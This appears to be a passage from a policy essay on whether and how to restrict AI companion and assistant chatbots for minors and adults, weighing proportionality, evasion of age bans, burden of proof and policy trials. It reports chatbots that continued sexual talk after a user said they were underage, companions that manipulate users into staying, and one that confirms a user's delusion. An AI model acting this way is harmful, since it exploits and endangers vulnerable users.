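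Requiring an age check before a chatbot engages in explicit sexual role-play resembles the Texas law, but banning chatbots that act as minors' friends is closer to the California law, because affection and conversation are not obscene. If *Brown* applies, a state would need better causal evidence than researchers now have about companions, and would have to explain why crisis safeguards or limits on manipulation were not enough. *Paxton* does not settle whether a state may make adults prove their age in order to keep minors from speech that minors have a right to receive. In August 2025, the Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

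States could argue that a chatbot's output isn't speech, or that they are regulating a product's design. In May 2025, a month before *Paxton*, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before a higher court could review either ruling. A rule against making users feel guilty for leaving might survive as a rule about manipulative design, but a ban on saying "I missed you" is harder to describe that way because it restricts what the chatbot says.

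## Weighing harm against access in particular cases

Courts in many countries ask whether a restriction on a right is proportionate, meaning that it does enough good to justify what it takes away. Legislators can use the same test before they pass a law, by asking four questions in order:

1. Is the harm serious, and does good evidence support it?
2. Does the restriction reduce that harm?
3. Would a milder measure do as well?
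4. Is what remains of the benefit worth the cost?

The order matters because each answer reduces the benefit that can be credited to the restriction. Someone who skips to the fourth question may compare all the harm that AI companions do with the drawbacks of a ban. But a ban removes only part of that harm, and a redesign might remove most of that part too. The final comparison should count only the benefit that a ban adds beyond the best milder measure.

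Australia's High Court has to answer similar questions about the social media ban in *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*, which it heard on 3 and 4 November 2026. *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* (Carson and Stone, 2026) reports that both sides appear to accept that the law has a legitimate aim and that it burdens political communication. They disagree about whether it is reasonably effective, whether a less restrictive law would do, and whether the aim outweighs the burden. A challenger who proposes an alternative must show that it is "obvious and compelling", so the court could uphold a law that a careful legislator would have rejected. The judges may not go through the questions one by one, since a majority has signalled, according to the Australian legal journal LSJ, that this three-part test is not compulsory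 in every such case.

Carson and Stone add that France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law in August because it did not adequately distinguish between types of platform. A law that treated every chatbot as a companion would be open to the same objection.

### What counts as a milder measure

The German Ethics Council's *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026) accepts stricter measures only if nothing else gives adequate protection or the risks are particularly serious. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "as good". Suppose a redesign would prevent 80% of a harm and a ban would prevent 90%. If 80% is adequate and the risks are not particularly serious, the Council's standard rules out the ban. Under the third question above, the ban is still an option, and the legislator must decide whether the extra ten percentage points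 are worth what minors would lose.

Young people seem to prefer the milder option. LifeLab, a health education programme in Southampton, reported in evidence to a British inquiry that 81% of its survey respondents supported restrictions on particular features, compared with 46% for a minimum age. These answers suggest that young people find feature restrictions less burdensome, but do not show which measure works better.

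In *Digital paternalism and adolescent autonomy* (2026), published in BMC Medical Ethics, Özçiftci and Demir judge the Australian ban by four principles from medical ethics: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. According to a summary for parents by Screenwise, they agree that platforms manipulate adolescents' decisions but find a total ban hard to defend. They expect it to cut some adolescents off from help, push others towards less secure services, and harm families with few resources the most. They would rather make companies design safer products for everyone and gradually give adolescents more freedom.

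The paper is a theoretical analysis, so its claims about what adolescents will do are predictions. Early Australian surveys did find more secrecy, but no clear shift to less secure services. Paternalism towards a 15-year-old can be justified, so a ban isn't wrong just because it is paternalistic.

*Virtual Boundaries* also starts from autonomy but comes close to the opposite conclusion. It argues that an appeal to autonomy cannot justify access, because autonomy requires informed and voluntary decisions, and platforms undermine these by exploiting adolescents' impulses. This is a good reason to give less weight to a manipulated choice. But a rule against manipulation would remove that reason and still let adolescents use the product. Anyone defending a ban must also argue that the product cannot work without manipulation, or that adolescents would use it badly even without manipulation.

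A measure that is milder for minors can be harsher for adults. If a legislature bans affectionate companion chatbots only for under-18s, a 35-year-old loses only some privacy at the age check. If it instead makes companies remove the affectionate behavior for everyone, a 15-year-old keeps a chatbot, but the 35-year-old loses something they knowingly chose. Removing deception or pleas not to log off for all users doesn't raise this problem.

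### Rights and consequences

A consequentialist, who judges policies only by their results, may answer the four questions differently from someone who starts with individual rights, even if they agree on the evidence.

The consequentialist answers the first question by counting every harm in proportion to its size and likelihood. The rights-based reader also asks whether the person accepted the risk. On this view, if a competent adult knowingly accepted it, the harm doesn't justify state interference, and the other three questions don't arise. On the second question, the consequentialist asks how much harm the ban prevents in total, while the rights-based reader asks whether it helps the people it restricts. A prudent 15-year-old who gains nothing from a ban is restricted to protect other adolescents. On the third, the consequentialist would choose a ban over a redesign if the ban's extra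 benefits even slightly outweighed its extra burdens. The rights-based reader would usually require the redesign if it protected minors well enough.

Some rights-based views support restrictions that consequentialists would oppose. Suppose a ban would spare one adolescent in 100 four units of harm but impose one unit on each of the other 99. A consequentialist would oppose the ban because it causes 99 units of harm to prevent four. Some rights-based philosophers compare individuals one at a time rather than adding small losses across people. They would support the ban because the vulnerable adolescent has more to lose than any other individual. Others treat liberty as a right that such comparisons cannot override, so they would oppose the ban whatever the numbers.

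### When users evade the ban

The model used earlier to set an age limit assumed that everyone obeys. In that model, p is the share of an age group who can use the product well, H is the harm to each person who cannot, and B is the benefit each capable user would lose. To allow for evasion, let:

- c be the share who comply with the ban
- D be the extra harm to each person who evades it, for example because they move to a less safe service or hide their use from their parents
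- K be the cost of age checks and enforcement, per person in the age group

The ban then does more good than harm when

c[(1 − p)H − pB] > (1 − c)D + K

The left-hand side is the net gain among those who obey, and the right-hand side is the harm from evasion plus the cost of running the ban. With the invented values p = 0.6, H = 4, B = 1, D = 0.2 and K = 0.05, the bracketed term is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so full compliance would gain 1 unit per person before costs.

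| Compliance (c) | Gain among those who obey | Harm from evasion plus running costs | Net effect per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.13 | +0.47 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.05 | +0.95 |

The same ban on the same adolescents does harm at 15% compliance and good at 60%. Writing G for the bracket and rearranging gives the break-even point:

c > (D + K)/(G + D)

Here it is 0.25/1.2, or about 21%. Low compliance is a realistic worry, as Australia has found. *Digital child protection in social networks* also cites a French finding that more than half of respondents had given false information to get past age checks.

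If D rose to 1, the break-even point would rise from 21% to about 53%. Many of the Australians who evaded the ban kept the account they had, so D may be close to zero for them. However, LifeLab warns that young people who stay on a platform after a restriction may be more exposed than before. According to the German Ethics Council, one reason is that companies have less incentive to make a product suitable for minors if minors may not use it. The Council also reports the counterargument that companies would build safer products to win young users back, but they would have that incentive only if the law allowed minors to use a safer version.

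K is easy to underestimate because part of it falls on adults. If a product has nine adult users for every minor, and each adult loses 0.02 by having to prove their age, that adds 0.18 per minor. This raises K to 0.23 and the break-even point to about 36%.

The model also shows why compliance affects the third question. Suppose a redesign cuts H from 4 to 2, takes nothing from capable users and gives nobody a reason to evade it, for a gain of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per person. With the original figures, the ban beats this only if more than about 88% of minors comply. A government that compares a perfectly enforced ban with a realistic redesign will therefore favour the ban too often. Assuming that companies will carry out the redesign faithfully is the reverse mistake.

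If vulnerable users comply less than capable ones, the ban needs a higher overall rate to break even, and may never get there.

### A romantic companion for a 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old has an AI boyfriend and the government proposes to bar under-18s from using romantic companions, as Britain plans to. The possible harm is serious, although lawsuits and forum posts show only what can happen, not how often. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user whose chatbot began flirting during role-play and kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. In that case, it was not enough to rely on the chatbot to change its behaviour once it learned the user's age.

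Supporters of the ban can argue that a 14-year-old has no other relationship to compare with the one they have with a chatbot, and loses little by waiting until 18. The users most at risk may also be the most attached. The German Ethics Council cites a survey in which children and adolescents under high psychosocial stress were more attached to chatbots and more often felt that a chatbot understood them better than a person does.

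Opponents of restrictions can cite the same survey, because these adolescents would lose the most comfort. Some of the young users studied by Namvarpour and colleagues felt that an age restriction took away something that had helped them cope. They accepted stronger protection against sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative support, and they wanted time to adjust.

A narrow ban would avoid most of these objections. It would prohibit romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots but still allow supportive ones and storytelling, and existing users would get a few weeks' notice. On present evidence, this ban is proportionate, but banning all supportive conversation would not be. The narrow ban would no longer be proportionate if researchers found that most 14-year-olds who lost a romantic companion chatbot replaced it with one on an unmoderated app.

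### A homework assistant for a 13-year-old

A ban on homework assistants is hard to justify under the third question because schools have alternatives. They can use a chatbot that gives hints, which did almost no harm in the Turkish trial, and they can give more weight to supervised work.

There is still a good argument for restriction at this age. The German Ethics Council points out that minors who leave too much to AI may never learn basic skills that adults already have. A 13-year-old can't easily tell which skills they are failing to learn. Hint-only tutors may not solve this if pupils ignore them, as many did in Tennessee.

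But a ban would take the most from pupils who have nobody at home to explain fractions, and very little from those whose parents can afford a tutor. For 13-year-olds, the evidence supports supervised use, better design and perhaps limits on unsupervised use for homework. A ban would be much easier to defend if long-term studies found that pupils who used AI at 13 still lagged behind at 16, even in schools that supervised most of their work.

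### A 16-year-old with suicidal thoughts

A 16-year-old who has used a general-purpose assistant for schoolwork all year tells it one night that they want to die. A law on companion apps would not cover this conversation.

The potential harm is extremely serious, so the second question matters most. A government might ban minors from using these assistants altogether. The best reason to do so is the number of conversations involved. If a company's safeguards fail in even one in a thousand conversations with adolescents in danger, many will be left unprotected, and some could die. But the 16-year-old may have told nobody else, and without the chatbot may stop talking about it rather than turn to a parent, which is the best reason against a ban.

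Ambrose recommends that policymakers address conversations about suicidal thoughts directly and opposes banning chatbots for all minors. This approach fits the evidence better than a ban. The law could require the assistant to withhold information about suicide methods, ask about immediate danger, continue the conversation and help the user reach a person. If the danger is immediate, the company should alert an adult. The adolescent should be able to name that adult in advance, because a parent may be part of the problem.

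A 35-year-old in the same state should get the same response, apart from the alert. The verdict on excluding minors would change if evidence showed that most adolescents without the chatbot told a friend, parent or doctor. Exclusion would then do much less harm and might save lives.

### Sexual role-play for a competent adult

Rights-based and consequentialist readers disagree sharply about whether to ban sexual role-play with chatbots for adults. If a 35-year-old knows the chatbot is software, enjoys the role-play and harms nobody, a rights-based reader sees no grounds for a ban. A consequentialist also has to consider how the role-play affects the user, and can argue that a chatbot that never refuses may leave some users more dependent on it or less willing to put up with a real partner, and that lonely users may be the last to notice.

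There is little direct evidence of this effect in adults, and some evidence that removal hurts, since many Replika users grieved when the company took erotic role-play away. Companies can also take milder measures, such as verifying ages, being honest about what the chatbot is and stopping it from pressing users to stay. On present evidence, a ban for adults is not justified even on consequentialist grounds.

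*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) objects that regulatory oversight ends at 18, although the brain and important skills keep developing until about 25. This may justify studying users aged 18 to 25 more closely, but it is not enough to justify restricting their access.

If the company deceived or manipulated users, the conclusion would change, because the state could then intervene without hard paternalism. Evidence that role-play made some users more likely to assault others would also matter, but as a reason to protect other people.

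### A companion for an adult in psychosis

In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality, for example by holding beliefs that no evidence can change. Suppose a 35-year-old is convinced that their AI companion is a captive woman who sends them coded messages, and the companion's replies support this belief. Soft paternalism permits interference here because the delusion is distorting the user's choices.

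The case for suspending the companion is that it feeds the delusion and that the user, when well, would want someone to intervene. But the company may have mistaken a healthy user for a sick one. Sudden removal could also make things worse by convincing the user that someone has silenced the captive. A diagnosis does not make a person incompetent in every matter, and a suspension meant to be temporary could last indefinitely for someone with a lasting illness.

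The company should therefore change the companion's behaviour before it takes the companion away. The companion can drop the role-play, stop confirming the belief and encourage contact with a clinician or someone the user trusts. If this protects the user as well as a suspension would, the suspension fails the third question.

That order would reverse if the user, when well, had asked the company to lock the account at the first signs of an episode. An earlier request never to be locked out should count against a lock, though it should not prevent an emergency response when someone's life is in danger.

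### Who bears the burden of proof

The evidence for these verdicts is weak, especially for minors. Jayathilake and Ma found that studies of children and chatbots took single measurements in short sessions, which cannot show how a child develops. McCoy and Marcus-Quinn (2025), in *Navigating youth, smartphones, and policy*, note that few studies of phones are longitudinal or experimental, and hardly any separate use for learning from use for fun. When evidence is this weak, the decision may depend on who has to prove their case.

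The precautionary argument puts the burden of proof on those who want access. It would take more than a decade to follow today's 10-year-olds into adult life, and by then any harm to them could be permanent. In *Debate*, one side of a published exchange about social media, health professionals use the precautionary approach to call for an immediate ban for under-16s. They argue that teaching children digital skills has not worked, because more children are being admitted to hospital for mental health problems. Rising admissions are a reason for urgency, but they don't show that social media caused the rise or that a ban would reverse it.

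Champion, Birrell and colleagues (2025) reply that most studies cannot establish causality. They draw on experience with preventing alcohol problems among adolescents, and would rather teach young people to limit harm and seek help than rely on prohibition. A ban can also do lasting harm to a cohort. Adolescents may miss a period in which they would have learned to manage these products, or lose help with schoolwork that they never make up for. *Developing Digital Self-Regulation in Adolescence* warns that restriction alone may not build the skills young people need to regulate themselves later.

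An invented example shows how precaution can mislead when it considers the risks of only one option. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI companions do each child a lasting harm of 10, and that a ban does each child a certain harm of 1. The ban prevents an expected harm of 2, so its net benefit is 1 per child. If there is also a 15% chance that the ban does each child a lasting harm of 10 through lost learning, it adds an expected harm of 1.5, and the net benefit becomes a net loss of 0.5 per child. When both options might cause permanent harm, a legislator cannot choose between them by precaution alone and has to estimate both risks, however roughly.

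It would be fairer to divide the burden of proof between companies and the state. A company that wants its chatbot to plead with minors to keep chatting should have to prove that this is safe, because the company profits from the feature and holds the data, and minors lose almost nothing without it. A state that wants to ban a whole category of product should have to show that the ban is likely to help, because it would take something valuable from people who may be using the product well. The state should also need more proof for more restrictive measures and less when the harm is more serious. A legislature needs little evidence to require a crisis response, and much more to ban a companion chatbot that a user has befriended over two years.

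Legal systems place the burden of proof differently. In Canada, a government that limits a constitutional right must justify the limit on the balance of probabilities. The German Ethics Council explains that German law lets the state overrule parents only if significant harm to the child is highly probable. This standard protects parents' authority to raise their children. A chatbot company has no such authority, so the state can reasonably restrict its design choices on weaker evidence.

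### Trials, expiry dates and staged access

When evidence is thin, a government can run a policy trial, introducing a restriction or permission in a limited or temporary form to measure its effects. It could ban AI companions for minors in a randomly chosen half of its regions two years before the rest. Researchers would measure friendships, sleep and requests for help in both groups, and would keep following participants after they turned 18. Australia could not make this comparison because its restriction started nationwide on a single date. Users can evade a regional ban by giving a false address, so a regulator might do better to have companies switch off one feature, such as memory of personal matters, for randomly chosen minors.

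Two years would be long enough to estimate c and D, and to see whether adolescents became distressed or more secretive, but too short to detect permanent harm. Expiry dates have the same limit. If a ban lapsed after three years unless legislators renewed it, a child who was 10 at the start would be only 13 at the vote. Legislators would know whether the ban was restricting access, but not how the child's adult relationships would turn out.

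A failed trial can also damage later policy. Clements (2026), in *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, calls a ban an "exhaustible resource" because once people have learned to get round it, a government struggles to restore their belief in it. Clements cites research in which only one in twenty Australians under 16 complied voluntarily. Carson and Stone see more value in patience because, if the High Court upholds the law, the regulator will have time to improve enforcement and Parliament to amend the law. Patience makes sense if enforcement is the problem and officials have a realistic plan to fix it. Otherwise, the trial measures only the effects of a rule that most people ignore. It is better to trial a narrow rule that a regulator can enforce from the first day than a broad rule that it can't enforce.

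Staged access also makes mistakes less harmful. *Social Media as a Driver of Obesity in Children and Adolescents* proposes stages for ages 6 to 18, with three age bands much like those of Garg and colleagues. If a stage begins a year too early or too late, the adolescent gains or loses a few features for a year rather than the whole product. But somebody still has to decide what each stage allows, and people who disagreed about the ban can also disagree about each stage.

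These methods can resolve factual disputes, such as whether banned users move to worse apps, but not the question of whether many adolescents should give up something small to spare a few a grave harm. Using them only postpones that decision, though postponing can be worthwhile if the temporary rule is easy to reverse.

### Experimenting on children

A policy trial on children needs a justification beyond the hope of learning something. If a university wanted to take an app away from 10,000 randomly chosen adolescents, an ethics committee would normally require their parents' permission and their own agreement, and would let anyone leave the study, whereas a statute imposes its restrictions without any of these protections.

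Defenders of trials can reply that companies are already running an experiment, since they released AI companions to minors with no comparison group or independent review. Doing nothing is therefore not a neutral choice, but that doesn't justify the state being equally careless. A better defence is that every new policy has uncertain effects on children, whether or not anyone measures them. A government that bans companions without collecting data exposes children to the same risks as one that runs a trial, but learns less about the policy's effects.

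Random assignment also requires that informed people really disagree about which option is better, a condition medical researchers accept for their own trials. Otherwise, officials would knowingly give one group the worse treatment. Informed people do disagree about companion memory and nightly time limits, but not about crisis safeguards, so no trial should withhold those safeguards from anyone.

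Franklin-Hall's condition that a restriction must be likely to benefit the adolescents who bear it limits trials further. It rules out a ban whose only expected benefit is that its results will help later cohorts. A 15-year-old subject to a statute has not volunteered to bear a risk for the sake of knowledge, as an adult can. Officials should therefore publish, before the trial begins, the results that would make them stop it early, such as a rise in self-harm among those who lost access, and give an independent body the power to stop it.
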